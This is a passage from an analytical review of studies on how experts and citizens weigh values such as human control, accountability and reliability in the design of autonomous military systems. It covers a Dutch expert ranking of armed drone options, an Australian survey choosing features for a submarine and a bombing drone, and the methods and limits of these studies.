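| C | Weapons aimed at the soldiers | Attacks automatically |
| D | Weapons aimed at the soldiers by three people, whose faces it matches to an opponent group with 99% confidence | Attacks automatically |
| E | The same as in D | Shares the identification with the commander and asks permission to attack |
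| F | | None of the options is acceptable |

Options B and C differ only in whether a person decides, and C and D differ only in face recognition. Options A to E all assume an armed autonomous aircraft is already overhead. An expert who would rather protect the soldiers another way could only choose F.

### The eight steps

In *Value Deliberation*, Pigmans (2020) developed the procedure for Dutch water policy. In one dispute, a plan to widen a river would have protected a city from flooding but harmed the farmland upstream, and some parties refused to speak to each other. Pigmans proposed that people in such a dispute discuss the values behind the proposed solutions before they argue about the solutions. The aim is mutual understanding, which may or may not lead to agreement.

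Verdiesen and Dignum moved the procedure online because of the pandemic. It has eight steps:

1. **Options.** In Pigmans's version, participants write the options or add to a list. Here the researchers supplied all six.
2. **Arguments.** In a questionnaire sent three days before the online session, participants gave an advantage and a disadvantage of each option. The most common advantages were early warning, the soldiers' safety and a quick response. The disadvantages included a late response, false identifications, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily, and the dehumanisation of the target.
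3. **First ranking.** Each participant ranked the options from most to least acceptable.
4. **Choice of values.** At the session, participants chose the values relevant to each option from a list of 16, and noted whether the option promoted or threatened them.
5. **Discussion.** They explained to each other why these values mattered.
6. **Second ranking.** They ranked the same options again.
7. **Comparison.** They discussed whether their rankings had changed. The researchers calculated the results only after the session, so nobody could yet see the group's totals.
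8. **Evaluation.** They talked about the process and named values that the list had left out.

The values the experts marked as relevant were safety, meaningful human control, proportionality, accountability, responsibility, predictability, reliability and explainability. The values they said were missing included distinction, necessity and precaution, which are principles of international humanitarian law, as well as accuracy, security, and the troops' mental and emotional health. The researchers had based their list on earlier research and a pilot with eight academics, yet it lacked most of the legal principles that govern an attack. This supports the advice of Umbrello and van de Poel to combine a list with open questions.

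### How a Borda count works

The researchers combined the individual rankings with a Borda count, which gives each option points according to its place on every ballot. In their version, first place is worth one point and last place six, so the option with the lowest total is the most acceptable to the group. The three ballots below are invented.

| Option | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Total | Voter 3 after discussion | New total |
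|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| E | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 4 | 13 | 5 | 14 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 | 4 | 13 |
| F | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 | 18 |

The group's first order is A, B, E, C, D, F. After the discussion, voter 3 swaps only C and D, and the other two voters change nothing. C rises to 14 points, D falls to 13, and the group's order becomes A, B, E, D, C, F. The same can happen with twelve voters if two options are one point apart.

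Pigmans chose this count because it needs only one round of voting and makes people commit themselves, whereas a rating scale would let them stay neutral. But the count can hide strong objections. A voter who puts F first rejects every proposed use of the aircraft but must still rank the other five options, and those rankings count as much as anyone else's. In a group of twelve, F could easily come last even if two members put it first. Designers who want to avoid features that a minority strongly opposes would have to look at the individual ballots.

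### What the experts preferred

Verdiesen and Dignum invited 33 experts, of whom 14 took part in two sessions. They discarded two people's answers because one had not filled in the first questionnaire in time and the other had finished the second before the discussion. The remaining 12 appear to have been three people from the Ministry of Defence, one from a non-governmental organisation, four researchers, two policymakers and two people from industry.

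The panel ranked the options A, B, E, C, D, F before the discussion and A, B, E, D, C, F after it, the same orders as in the invented example. In both rounds, it ranked all three options that leave the decision to a person above both automatic attacks. This preference for an autonomous weapon that does not use its ability to attack on its own is the study's most useful result for a designer.

The swap between C and D concerned face recognition. Before the discussion, the group preferred an automatic attack without it, but afterwards they preferred one with it. When the aircraft had to ask permission, the group ranked the version without face recognition (B) higher both before and after the discussion. Perhaps some participants wanted more evidence if no human would check the target, but saw less reason to identify faces if a commander would. One participant was very uncomfortable with the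 recognition software and compared the scenario to "big brother".

The panel disagreed about the stated confidence of 99%. Military participants without expertise in computer vision thought it made the system more reliable. A computer vision expert thought 99% was too uncertain, and that the addition was no improvement because it made the system harder to understand.

The expert had good reason to be cautious. A confidence score is the software's estimate, and 99% can be read as one error in a hundred only if tests under similar conditions have shown that such scores are accurate. Faces seen from the air, partly hidden by a rock, may look very different from the pictures the developers used. The scenario also does not specify whether the 99% applies to each face or to all three together. If the score is accurate and applies to each face, and the errors are independent, the chance that all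 three matches are right is 0.99³, or about 97%.

Both sides in this exchange cared about reliability, so a survey that only asked people which values mattered to them would have missed the disagreement. The exchange also suggests a risk in displaying "99%" on the operator's screen. The number could reassure the people who are least able to judge what it means, and they may be the ones who approve the attack.

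### Did the discussion change anyone's mind?

Verdiesen and Dignum conclude that discussing values "leads to changes in perception" of how acceptable the options are, but their evidence is much weaker than this claim suggests. Two neighbouring options swapped places, and a single ballot could have caused the swap. They ran no statistical test, which they explained by saying their data were qualitative, and they had no control group that ranked the options twice without discussing values in between. People often answer slightly differently when they repeat a difficult ranking, especially between options they dislike about equally.

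The participants' own accounts don't settle the matter. Some had changed their order deliberately, and one explained that the discussion had altered the way she read the options. But most replied that they had not changed their order, or had not meant to. Verdiesen and Dignum infer that some changed it unconsciously, which is possible, but inconsistent answers would look the same.

The order of the options in the questionnaire may also explain the result. The version printed in the paper's appendix lists them as A, B, E, D, C, F for both rankings, which is the same as the group's final order. The paper does not explain why. If participants saw this order on screen, anyone who left it unchanged, or moved only the options they felt strongly about, would have pushed the group towards the second result. The printed order may have another cause, but the match casts some doubt on the finding, which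 rests on a single swap.

Pigmans's own pilots produced larger changes. In two workshops on water policy, 14 of the 15 participants changed their rankings after discussing values. In the workshop on medicines in the water system, seven of the nine participants put the same option first at the start, and only one did at the end. These workshops had no control group either, but repeated guessing would hardly produce such a shift. Opinions on water treatment may be less fixed than opinions on autonomous weapons.

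A changed ranking is an imperfect measure of understanding, because people who understand their opponents better may become surer of their own view. For a citizens' summit in Rotterdam, Pigmans therefore also asked participants whether they understood other perspectives better, and calculated how close each person's ranking was to the group's typical ranking. These two measures could have shown whether the experts in the weapons study had moved closer together and whether they felt they understood each other better.

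Verdiesen and Dignum defend their small sample with the concept of "information power". A qualitative study needs fewer participants if its question is narrow, the participants know the subject well, it builds on established theory, the discussion is good and the analysis covers a single case. They also asked four outside experts to comment on the results, and the two who replied said they could use them in their own work.

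This is a fair defence of the study as a way to collect values and arguments. Twelve experts were enough to bring out the dispute over the 99%, which many laypeople might have missed. But information power doesn't support the claim that discussion changes views, which depends on a comparison. So few people also can't show how common an opinion is, which would take a large public survey. Verdiesen and Dignum didn't invite laypeople because they thought laypeople would add no qualitative data. But people who live along such a road would surely have something to add, and the two researchers accept that non-experts might well rank the options differently and choose other values.

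Verdiesen and Dignum do not expect deliberation to bring supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to a mutual understanding on whether anyone should deploy them, even though the method aims for such understanding. The participants did gain some insight into each other's positions, and Verdiesen and Dignum still think the method could make a one-sided debate more balanced. They suggest holding online sessions before the United Nations meetings on autonomous weapons, so that diplomats hear from people outside the delegations.

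### A survey with comparison groups

An earlier survey had the comparison groups that the panel lacked. *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum, 2019) reports 239 usable responses from the Dutch Ministry of Defence, 149 from military staff and 90 from civilian staff. A separate sample of 294 civilians came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

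The survey used the scenario that Boshuijzen-van Burken later criticised as remote from civilian life. A drone protecting a convoy near Mosul attacks a car carrying armed insurgents, killing the four people inside and five children playing nearby. The scenario had three versions, with a human-operated drone, an autonomous drone, and an autonomous drone that "independently deliberates" and weighs the pros and cons before attacking. Respondents then rated nine statements from 0 to 100.

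Defence staff gave the human-operated drone a low average of 36 for respecting human dignity, presumably because five children had died, and gave both autonomous versions less than 30. They trusted the human-operated drone more (41 against 30) and worried about it less (53 against 67 or more). The online civilians also worried more about the autonomous drones, but they saw no difference in dignity or trust.

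Defence staff blamed the human-operated drone more than the autonomous ones, while the online civilians did the opposite. This result is hard to interpret because respondents rated the statement "The drone is to blame for the action". Some defence staff may have been thinking of the pilot, and others may have refused to blame a machine. The ratings do not show whom respondents would hold accountable for the children's deaths, and a designer would need to know this to decide whose actions the system should record.

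The researchers acknowledge that neither sample was representative, that they had not tested their questions beforehand, and that anxiety is an emotion, not a moral value. The survey is still better evidence than the panel that autonomy itself affects how people judge an attack, because the attack had the same outcome in every version.

### From values to checks in the Glass Box

Verdiesen and Dignum wanted the panel's values to feed into the Glass Box, a method for checking whether a system respects a value without looking inside it. *Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) describes two stages. In the interpretation stage, designers and stakeholders build a values hierarchy whose requirements concern only the system's inputs and outputs. In the observation stage, people or software check whether the system meets these requirements.

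Their example is a system that decides on mortgages. The stakeholders might agree that, from the customer's point of view, the bank respects privacy if it uses only personal information that the tax agency already has. The requirement is then that nobody enters any other data, which an auditor can check even if the system is a neural network that no one can explain. Fairness is harder to check, because confirming that similar applicants received the same treatment takes data on many applicants. Monitoring a norm may therefore take much more work than writing it down.

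Verdiesen and colleagues adapted the method to military drones and required a review whenever a flight violates a norm. Verdiesen and Dignum describe review as a third stage that holds people accountable and provides lessons that shape the interpretation for the next deployment.

To see how a value from the panel could pass through these stages, suppose the stakeholders decide that meaningful human control requires a commander to approve each attack. The requirement would be that the aircraft fires no missile without a recorded approval for the specific target. During observation, software would compare the log of missiles fired with the log of approvals. If a missile had no matching approval, the case would go to review, which might show that the commander had approved a different target or that the software had lost the approval message.

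This example is invented, because Verdiesen and Dignum left the norms and requirements to a later phase of the research. The surveillance drone simulation in Verdiesen's thesis used norms from existing defence rules, so the panel's values did not shape it.

The ranking is also hard to apply in practice, because options A, B and E all need a working radio link, while the drone version of the Glass Box assumes a flight without contact. Verdiesen prefers the term "human oversight" to "meaningful human control", partly because nobody can step in once an autonomous weapon has been launched. Any norm based on the panel's ranking would therefore have to cover what the aircraft does when the enemy jams the link and it sees weapons aimed at the soldiers. The ranking suggests that it should hold its fire, but with the link jammed it could not warn the soldiers either, and the experts were never asked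 to choose under those conditions.

### Letting soldiers experience the task first

People who rank a few sentences on a screen may not realise what each option would demand of them. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) propose that designers immerse stakeholders in a morally sensitive task before mapping their values. They tried this with eight soldiers at TNO, the institute behind the lung-disease workshops. The soldiers walked on a treadmill through a virtual town after an explosion in a block of flats. They worked with unarmed, dog-shaped robots to find victims, while a second team secretly looked for possible attackers.

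A week later, the soldiers returned for a workshop on values. The resulting map has three layers. The mission layer includes justice, peace, privacy, and the safety of both citizens and troops. The robot layer includes accuracy and reliability, and the layer for cooperation between people and robots includes trust, training and accountability. Speed conflicted with care, and one soldier would always put care first. Another thought troops who cared most about their own safety might as well have stayed at home.

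The simulation also revealed practical problems. Several soldiers wanted human control, but not if it meant approving many of the robot's actions, because that would add to their workload. They felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. Unlike the Dutch weapons panel, which had not got as far as setting requirements, Van Diggelen and colleagues turned these complaints into requirements for the next design. It had to limit communication and help soldiers keep track of the robots' location and activities.

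The complaint about workload also applies to option B, because frequent requests for permission to attack could make approval a formality, as with the commander who signs forty flight approvals in an hour. Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest making more of the decisions before the mission, when there is time to think. But they point out that people who decide in advance know less about the situation in which the machine will act.

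The trial does not show that immersion brings out different values from a written scenario, since no second group worked from text alone. It also placed everyone in the position of a soldier. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend including ethicists and representatives of civilians in such analyses, but nobody in this trial experienced the search as a resident of the flats.

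## Australian citizens choose features for a military submarine and a drone

In 2023, 1,980 Australians took part in an online survey in which they chose features, within a limited budget, for two autonomous military systems: a submarine that clears mines and a drone that drops bombs. The survey was part of a project by Christine Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues at the University of New South Wales in Canberra to build an ethical framework for developers of autonomous systems in defence. Unlike the Dutch expert panel, the survey had enough participants to estimate how common each view was.

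### Whom the researchers asked

*Value Sensitive Design Meets Participatory Value Evaluation for Autonomous Systems in Defence* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Spruit and colleagues, 2023) describes the early stages of the project. The researchers chose stakeholders using critical systems heuristics, a method that gives affected stakeholders priority over involved ones. The concerns of affected people also determine who else should take part. If they worry about their health, for example, the researchers should invite a medical expert.

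The researchers' list of stakeholders included soldiers, developers, politicians, lawyers, industry, non-governmental organisations, Australian citizens and the citizens of hostile nations. They invited 18 people to interviews and spoke to seven, among them ethicists, engineers, former military personnel and a representative of the international community. The interviews were partly meant to find groups that the list had missed. Two that came up were people under 25, who have grown up with online platforms, and people over 60, whose habits may differ from those in the data that autonomous systems learn from.

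The researchers did not recruit two groups with a great deal at stake, serving members of the Australian Defence Force and people outside Australia, because getting ethics approval for either would have taken longer than their funding lasted. Former military personnel could represent serving members to some extent. The researchers had listed citizens of hostile states as affected, but only a few representatives of "the international community" stood in for them.

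Some Australians were hard to include as well. The researchers tried without success to discuss the survey with neurodiverse people and possibly Indigenous groups, and the survey's format may not have suited blind people. Indigenous Australians would have been the obvious people to consult on two questions Boshuijzen-van Burken raised in an article by UNSW (2023), namely how a drone could know that the land below it is sacred to Indigenous people and whether it should know.

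### Fifty-one values in two hours

For the next stage, the researchers held a group decision room, a focus group in which everyone types at the same time and nobody knows who wrote what. Participants normally sit in one room, but here they joined a video call and moved sticky notes around a shared online whiteboard, using the names of fruits and animals as pseudonyms. The anonymity is meant to reduce the influence of rank and self-confidence, which matters when a former officer and a junior engineer discuss a weapon.

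Of the 46 people invited, 17 came. The method puts affected people first, but 12 of the 17 worked in engineering, law or ethics. Only one participant gave an age over 60, although the interviews had shown that older people needed a bigger role.

In two hours, the participants listed threats to Australia, proposed autonomous systems that could counter them, and named 51 values. They then matched values to particular systems, marked clashes, separated "must have" from "nice to have" and turned some values into requirements. The researchers had given them a list of examples from published AI principles, which partly explains why they named so many familiar terms, such as accountability and traceability.

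The threats were less predictable. Every interviewee had mentioned climate change, and it came up often in the session too, as did armed conflict and economic instability. Australia had recently had severe bushfires and floods. Many participants therefore chose to work on a drone that plants trees, as well as one that drops bombs and a vessel that clears mines. They asked for privacy as a feature of the tree-planting drone but not of the two military systems. They wanted the bombing drone to be explainable and have a human in the loop, but did not ask for either in the tree-planting drone. The researchers concluded that principles for AI should be specific to a context of use, though they admit that one session with 17 people is a weak basis for broad conclusions.

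For the bombing drone, the participants suggested logging its decisions, messaging a human before each attack and releasing videos for outsiders to review. They saw a conflict between keeping a human in the loop and responding quickly, but thought it came mainly from distrust of the machine rather than from technical limits.

The researchers chose the bomber and the mine-clearing vessel for the survey because the session had produced enough material on both, and because one is offensive and the other defensive. They turned the values into design features, using some ideas from the session and adding their own. They also asked experts on autonomous systems whether the features and their prices were realistic.

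### Two design tasks and a budget

The Australian survey used participatory value evaluation, a method from economics that puts citizens in the position of a decision-maker. They see what each option would do, choose among the options within a constraint such as a budget, and explain their choices in writing. Dutch researchers have used the method on flood protection and transport, and to ask about 30,000 citizens how the government should relax its COVID-19 lockdown. Boshuijzen-van Burken, de Vries and colleagues (2024) report the Australian results in *Autonomous military systems beyond human control* and believe their survey was the first to apply the method to military technology.

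The researchers recruited participants from a commercial online panel between March and May 2023, and weighted the answers so that the sample matched the Australian population in gender, age and education. According to the recruitment page, *autonomous systems study*, the submarine questions took about ten minutes and the drone questions about five.

| | Submarine | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Standard version | Detonates a mine by itself if it is 99% sure that it has found one | Finds and strikes targets by itself, and has hit the intended target in 98% of cases |
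| How people chose | Four sliders with four positions each | Seven features to take or leave |
| What they could add | Human control, sonar sensors, batteries, and parts from Australia and its allies | Human-assisted decisions, video recordings of bombings, an emergency communication system, extra battery power, a geographical restriction, a swarm mode, and a clasp for spreading seeds |

The seed clasp was presumably left over from the session's tree-planting theme. The budget covered at most about a quarter of the options in each task. A meter turned from green to orange to red as people spent money, and nobody could submit a design that went over budget.

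### What people chose for the submarine

Participants increased human control less often than any other feature. They left the submarine fully autonomous in 31% of cases. In 61%, they moved the slider one step, so that the submarine needed permission when it was less than 99% certain. In only 6% did they want it to ask permission every time, and in 1% they also wanted hourly monitoring.

Support for human control was weaker than the 61% suggests, because these participants accepted that the submarine would detonate a mine without human approval whenever it was 99% confident. Including those who changed nothing, 92% of participants left that decision to the submarine.

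Averages like these can hide groups of people who want opposite things. Latent class analysis is a statistical method for finding such groups when nobody knows in advance who belongs to which. It assumes that the population consists of a few hidden groups, each with its own probability of making each choice. Software then estimates the group sizes and probabilities that make the observed answers most likely. Adding groups always improves the fit, so researchers use a criterion that penalises complexity to choose the number of groups. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tried one to six groups and chose four for the submarine.

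The table shows the average slider position in each group, where 0 is the far left, 100 is the far right and the second of the four positions is about 33. The group names are only descriptive.

| | A little of everything | Reliable machine | Human control | No changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of participants | 69% | 15% | 8% | 9% |
| Human control | 27 | 8 | 71 | 2 |
| Reliability (batteries) | 30 | 69 | 16 | 1 |
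| Sensitivity (sonar) | 40 | 38 | 17 | 3 |
| Self-sustainability (parts) | 43 | 28 | 18 | 1 |
| Support autonomous systems that strike targets | 55% | 65% | 33% | 44% |

The second and third groups disagree about what makes a submarine safe. People who bought batteries and sensors often wrote that they could do without human control as long as the technology worked well. Those who raised human control the most tended to distrust the technology altogether, and some feared that machines would take over the world.

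The last group barely touched the sliders. Its members may have had technical trouble, found no features worth buying or not taken the survey seriously. Nearly all of them are among the 31% who "left the submarine fully autonomous", so more than a quarter of that 31% may have expressed no view on human control.

### What people chose for the drone

Video recordings were the drone's most popular feature, followed closely by emergency communication. Human-assisted decisions came fourth, at 28%. The analysis found three groups.

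| Feature | All participants | No human decision (58%) | Emergency communication (23%) | Human decision (19%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video recordings of bombings | 40% | 42% | 34% | 38% |
| Emergency communication system | 39% | 28% | 100% | 0% |
| Extra battery power | 32% | 45% | 0% | 29% |
| Human-assisted decisions | 28% | 0% | 42% | 99% |
| Geographical restriction | 26% | 30% | 16% | 23% |
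| Clasp for spreading seeds | 18% | 25% | 0% | 18% |
| Swarm mode | 10% | 16% | 3% | 0% |

These figures also show how the method assigns a person to a group. Out of every 100 participants, about 39 bought emergency communication: all 23 in the second group, about 16 of the 58 in the first, and nobody in the third. Based on that choice alone, someone who bought it has a 59% chance of belonging to the second group (23 out of 39). If they also bought human-assisted decisions, which nobody in the first group did, they must belong to the second.

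The budget partly shaped the groups. In each group, the shares add up to about two features per person, so anyone who chose human-assisted decisions had room for roughly one more. This affects how to interpret the popularity of video. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues argue that people who wanted a human decision preferred remedies that involve people, such as video that someone reviews, to purely technical ones such as batteries. Video did make up a larger share of the remaining choices among supporters of human decisions. The table shows video as slightly more popular in the group that wanted no human decision, but people in that group had almost two free choices each, while supporters of human decisions had only about one.

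People's opinion of autonomous systems predicted which group they belonged to, as did whether they would support a son or daughter joining the armed forces. Gender, age, education and region did not predict it in either task. The differences between groups were modest. Even in the group where almost everybody chose human-assisted decisions for the drone, 46% supported developing autonomous technologies that detect and strike targets, compared with 59% in the group where nobody chose them.

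### People's own reasons

Two researchers drew up a list of values and concerns from the explanations of 300 participants, then applied it to the explanations of 700. They found that people often chose a feature for a different reason from the one the designers had in mind.

The researchers had included video recordings of bombings to serve accountability and accuracy. Many participants wanted the recordings for verification, to check whether the drone had hit the right target and to settle disputes about the facts. Others wanted engineers to learn from the footage and improve the drone.

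These uses call for different designs. Engineers who want to improve the software need detailed sensor data, which they can keep private. To settle a dispute with the other side, the armed forces would need footage that outsiders can trust, probably with protection against tampering and a rule about who may see it. A designer who knew only that 40% of the public wanted video could not tell which design to build.

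Verification and accountability are more closely linked than the researchers suggest. Some participants mentioned war crimes, and one named accountability. Anyone who has to judge the conduct of an attack needs evidence of what the bomb hit, so verification also supports accountability. The paper doesn't report how many participants gave each reason, so its conclusion depends heavily on how the researchers separated the two values.

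The researchers had treated human control as a value in itself, but participants mostly saw human-assisted decisions as a way to prevent mistakes or make sure that someone would answer for them. One wanted to be certain that the target "isn't a party boat or something". People who value human control for these reasons might give it up if the drone proved more accurate than its operators, but those who think it wrong for a machine to decide to kill would not.

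Participants may have understood "emergency communication system" in different ways. One thought of friendly fire, while others wrote about bushfires that had cut off their telephones and internet, or about remote areas with poor reception. They probably did not all have the same equipment in mind, or equipment that had much to do with a bomber. The 39% figure for this feature is therefore hard to turn into a requirement.

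### Can a choice reveal a value?

Participatory value evaluation assumes that people show what matters to them when they cannot have everything. But their choices depend on price as well as value. Suppose each feature *j* is worth *v*ⱼ to a participant and costs *c*ⱼ, and the budget is *B*. The participant looks for the set of features with the highest total worth whose total cost is no more than *B*.

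Suppose the budget is 10. Human-assisted decisions are worth 5 to this participant and cost 7, while video and batteries are worth 3 each and cost 5 each. Buying human-assisted decisions would leave 3, too little for either of the others. Video and batteries together use the whole budget and are worth 6, so the participant buys those, although human-assisted decisions matter more to them than either one. If the price of human-assisted decisions falls to 5, the participant can buy them and video, which are worth 8 together, so their choice changes even though their values haven't.

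The Australian researchers consulted experts to make the prices realistic, so the choices are more useful to someone working with similar prices. But they don't show what people would choose at different prices. If everyone sees the same price list, the analyst cannot separate how much participants value a feature from how its price affects their choices. Varying the prices between participants would help.

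The shares also depend on the length of the list. The seven shares for the drone add up to 193%, so participants bought just under two features each, and an average of 28% bought any given feature. The share for human-assisted decisions was also 28%. If the list had included three more features and participants had made the same number of purchases, the average would have dropped to 19%. The 28% therefore doesn't measure the share of Australians who want a human to decide about bombing.

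Participants also chose features in response to the standard designs. They were told that the drone hit its intended target in 98% of cases, and human-assisted decisions might have been more popular if the figure had been 80%. Neither list of features included an option to reject the system, so an Australian who thought that nobody should build a bombing drone could only choose its features. The Dutch experts could say that none of the options was acceptable.

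These problems seriously affect comparisons between the two tasks, because the submarine's slider allowed a small step while the drone's feature was all or nothing. For the submarine, 68% added some human control, compared with 28% for the drone, which suggests that people wanted more control over clearing mines than over dropping bombs. But only 7% wanted the submarine to ask permission every time, and by that measure people wanted more control over the drone.

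Participants explained in their own words that a submarine deep under water puts few people at risk and that a human has to watch over bombs dropped where people live. These explanations fit the second comparison, but the numbers alone are not enough to choose between the two, because the tasks differed in the danger to people, the way of choosing and the values on offer. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues accept that they cannot separate these causes. They report that 23% of those who left the submarine autonomous wanted human-assisted decisions for the drone, so some people distinguish between the two machines. That share is slightly below the 28% of all participants who wanted such decisions, so people who did without human control in one task were a little more likely to do without it in the other.

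*Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) directly tested inferring people's values from their choices, using a participatory value evaluation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. In that evaluation, 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six policies, and 876 of them explained at least one choice. Annotators had marked the values mentioned in each explanation.

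The researchers first estimated each person's values from the points alone. They made a table of which values were relevant to each policy, then scored each value by adding up the points the person had given to the policies relevant to it. Someone who gave the six policies 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20 points would score 100 for cost-effectiveness, 80 for cooperation, 70 for nature and landscape, 60 for leadership and 30 for self-determination.

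Cost-effectiveness was relevant to all six policies, so this calculation gave it a score of 100 for every participant, whatever they had chosen. On points alone, it came first or joint first for all 1,376 people.

Liscio and colleagues then corrected each person's table using their written reasons. If someone supported a policy and mentioned only nature, the researchers no longer counted its low cost as a reason for that person's support. They assume that people who have weighed their values before choosing will mention those values when they explain the choice. The corrected rankings matched human evaluators' judgements better than rankings based on choices alone.

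Written reasons can also be unreliable, since people may leave out what seems obvious or think of a respectable reason afterwards. Sometimes a person's choices and reasons really do conflict. Liscio and colleagues propose software that picks out the people whose choices and reasons differ most and asks them whether its interpretation is correct. In a simulation with the existing data, this worked about as well as standard methods of deciding whose texts to check first. In the Australian survey, such a follow-up question could have established what people meant by an emergency communication system.

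### Surveys without a budget

Most studies of public opinion on military AI ask people directly what they think of it. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues cite a 2019 poll in which 61% of respondents across 26 countries opposed lethal autonomous weapons. They suspect that people asked in this way overstate how much they care about a value because they don't have to give anything up for it, a problem economists call hypothetical bias. Giving participants a budget reduces this bias but does not remove it, since the money in the Australian survey was imaginary and the participants would never have to serve alongside the drone they chose.

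Before the design tasks, the Australian researchers also asked participants directly whether they supported developing autonomous technologies that can detect and strike a target. Of the participants, 54% were in favour, 33% were against and 13% were undecided. The 33% comprises 25% who were opposed unless the machines were better at the task than humans and 8% who were opposed even then. The researchers emphasise that a third of the public opposed such systems when asked directly but then chose various features for them in the design tasks. That is less surprising if three quarters of these opponents cared how well the machine performed, since they would want to choose features such as better sensors.

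*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), a much larger survey published in May 2026, asked 9,000 people in nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. The countries included China, Germany, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not Australia. Three of the uses, such as finding supply routes in satellite images or recommending ways to evacuate, did not directly involve lethal force. The other three did: identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

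Respondents in every country found the autonomous defence system the least acceptable use, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. Differences between countries made up only about 5% of the variation in ratings, far less than differences within countries.

Jungherr and colleagues also found that the best predictor of support for military AI was a belief that AI benefits society. A one-point rise on that scale was associated with 0.45 points more support. Readiness to use military force was the second-best predictor. Principled opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions was almost unrelated to people's average rating of the six uses, although it was associated with a lower rating of the autonomous defence system. People who saw more risks in AI were slightly more supportive, which the researchers had not expected. Perhaps these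 people thought that such a powerful technology was too dangerous to leave to other countries.

People in all nine countries were most reluctant to accept machines that kill without a human decision, and many Australians likewise wrote that bombs call for a human in the loop. Otherwise, the two surveys measure different things. Respondents in the nine-country survey could rate all six uses as completely appropriate or reject them all, so the results show which uses people find less acceptable but not what they would give up for more human control. The Australian tasks show what people would buy with a given sum, but not whether they wanted the weapon at all. A ministry deciding whether to acquire an autonomous bomber would therefore learn more from a survey like the nine-country one. Once it had decided to acquire the bomber, a survey like the Australian one would be more useful.

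### When does a preference count as a value?

Even if the survey had none of these technical faults and measured exactly what Australians wanted, an objection that the philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits raised in 2011 would still apply. Designers who use value sensitive design ask stakeholders for their values, but according to Manders-Huits the method gives them no way to tell "genuine moral values from mere preferences, wishes and whims" (quoted in Conwill, Levis and colleagues, *Design Patterns for the Common Good*, 2025). A survey can establish what people want but not whether they ought to have it, however many people respond.

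The founders of the method agree in *Value Sensitive Design* that "is" does not imply "ought", and that an empirical account of the world is not enough to motivate values. They and their critics disagree about what designers should add to that account. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* lists the related complaints that designers can pass off their own views as the result of consulting others, and that the method offers no moral justification for trading one value against another. The second complaint matters more for a survey that consists of trade-offs.

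Manders-Huits proposed combining the method with an explicit ethical theory, and several researchers have tried this. *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* describes van Wynsberghe's work on healthcare robots, which uses the ethics of care to assess a robot by four moral elements (attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness) and adapts the design to the place, the task and the people. Capability sensitive design starts from what people are really able to do and be. Conwill and colleagues used virtue ethics to look for features of existing social media that uphold the principles of Catholic social teaching, and described seven. In interviews, 24 technology researchers and practitioners found that, overall, the features expressed the relevant virtues.

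Such a theory gives designers a reason to overrule a whim, but it moves the disagreement to the choice of theory. The 24 interviewees could confirm that a feature fits Catholic social teaching, but this would not persuade someone who rejects that teaching. An autonomous drone that kills fewer bystanders than a human pilot might be preferable under a theory that counts only consequences, but forbidden under a theory of duties because no person has decided on each death. This is roughly why Friedman and her co-author Hendry refuse to commit the method to one theory. According to *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, they regard moral discourse as "rife with disagreement" and offer their list of values as a starting point.

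Another reply relies on a fair procedure. In *Bringing Discourse Ethics to Value Sensitive Design*, Yetim (2011) draws on discourse ethics, which holds that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could accept it in a free exchange of reasons. Such an exchange would rule out wishes that people can't defend to others. The Australian project's anonymous session was something like this, but the survey's participants never had to respond to anyone. The requirement is also very hard to meet for a weapon, because the people affected include those it may kill.

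*Ethics and Values in Design*, a review, describes a more practical suggestion from Manders-Huits and Zimmer. They recommend giving a technical team a "values advocate" to discover and clarify values and deliberately build them into the design. This at least makes someone responsible for the moral judgement, though the advocate still has to justify it.

In defence, the law settles part of the question, since a drone that could not spare civilians would be illegal however few people bought the geographical restriction. Boshuijzen-van Burken's appeal to the Martens clause would give public opinion some legal weight, but the survey is an awkward way to measure the public conscience. Some matters of conscience are things people would refuse whatever they were offered in return, and a task that puts a price on everything gives them no way to express that refusal.

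Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe their findings as a signpost for decision-makers and an input for design. They do not claim that the most popular features are the right ones, and they report no change to a real submarine or drone. For guiding decisions and design, the written reasons are more useful than the percentages. A quarter of participants wanted at least half of the submarine's parts to come from Australia and its allies, and some explained that this would help Australian workers. That is a legitimate interest, but it gives people elsewhere no reason to accept the design. The participant who wanted a human to make sure that the drone did not bomb a party boat gave a reason that the people on the boat would share.

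## An ethics review of a command system for uncrewed vehicles

Australian defence scientists reviewed an imagined successor to Allied IMPACT, software that lets one operator control many uncrewed vehicles, to find out which values such a system might put at risk. One person worked through a list of ethical topics for a few months with the help of specialists. This was a less demanding method than the one used two years later, when Australian citizens chose features for a submarine and a drone. Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022), in *Case Study*, call their review the first formal application of *A method for ethical AI in Defence*, a 2021 technical report that shares its title with a 2022 article about the targeting aid Athena AI.

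### Five facets, twenty topics and three tools

The method grew out of a workshop in Canberra in mid-2019. Its 104 participants came from 45 organisations, including arms manufacturers, universities and the International Committee of the Red Cross. Each table covered one military use of AI, and participants wrote "hypotheses" about what AI ought or ought not to do. They could then use an online platform to vote on each other's hypotheses, attach evidence for or against them, and rate the evidence.

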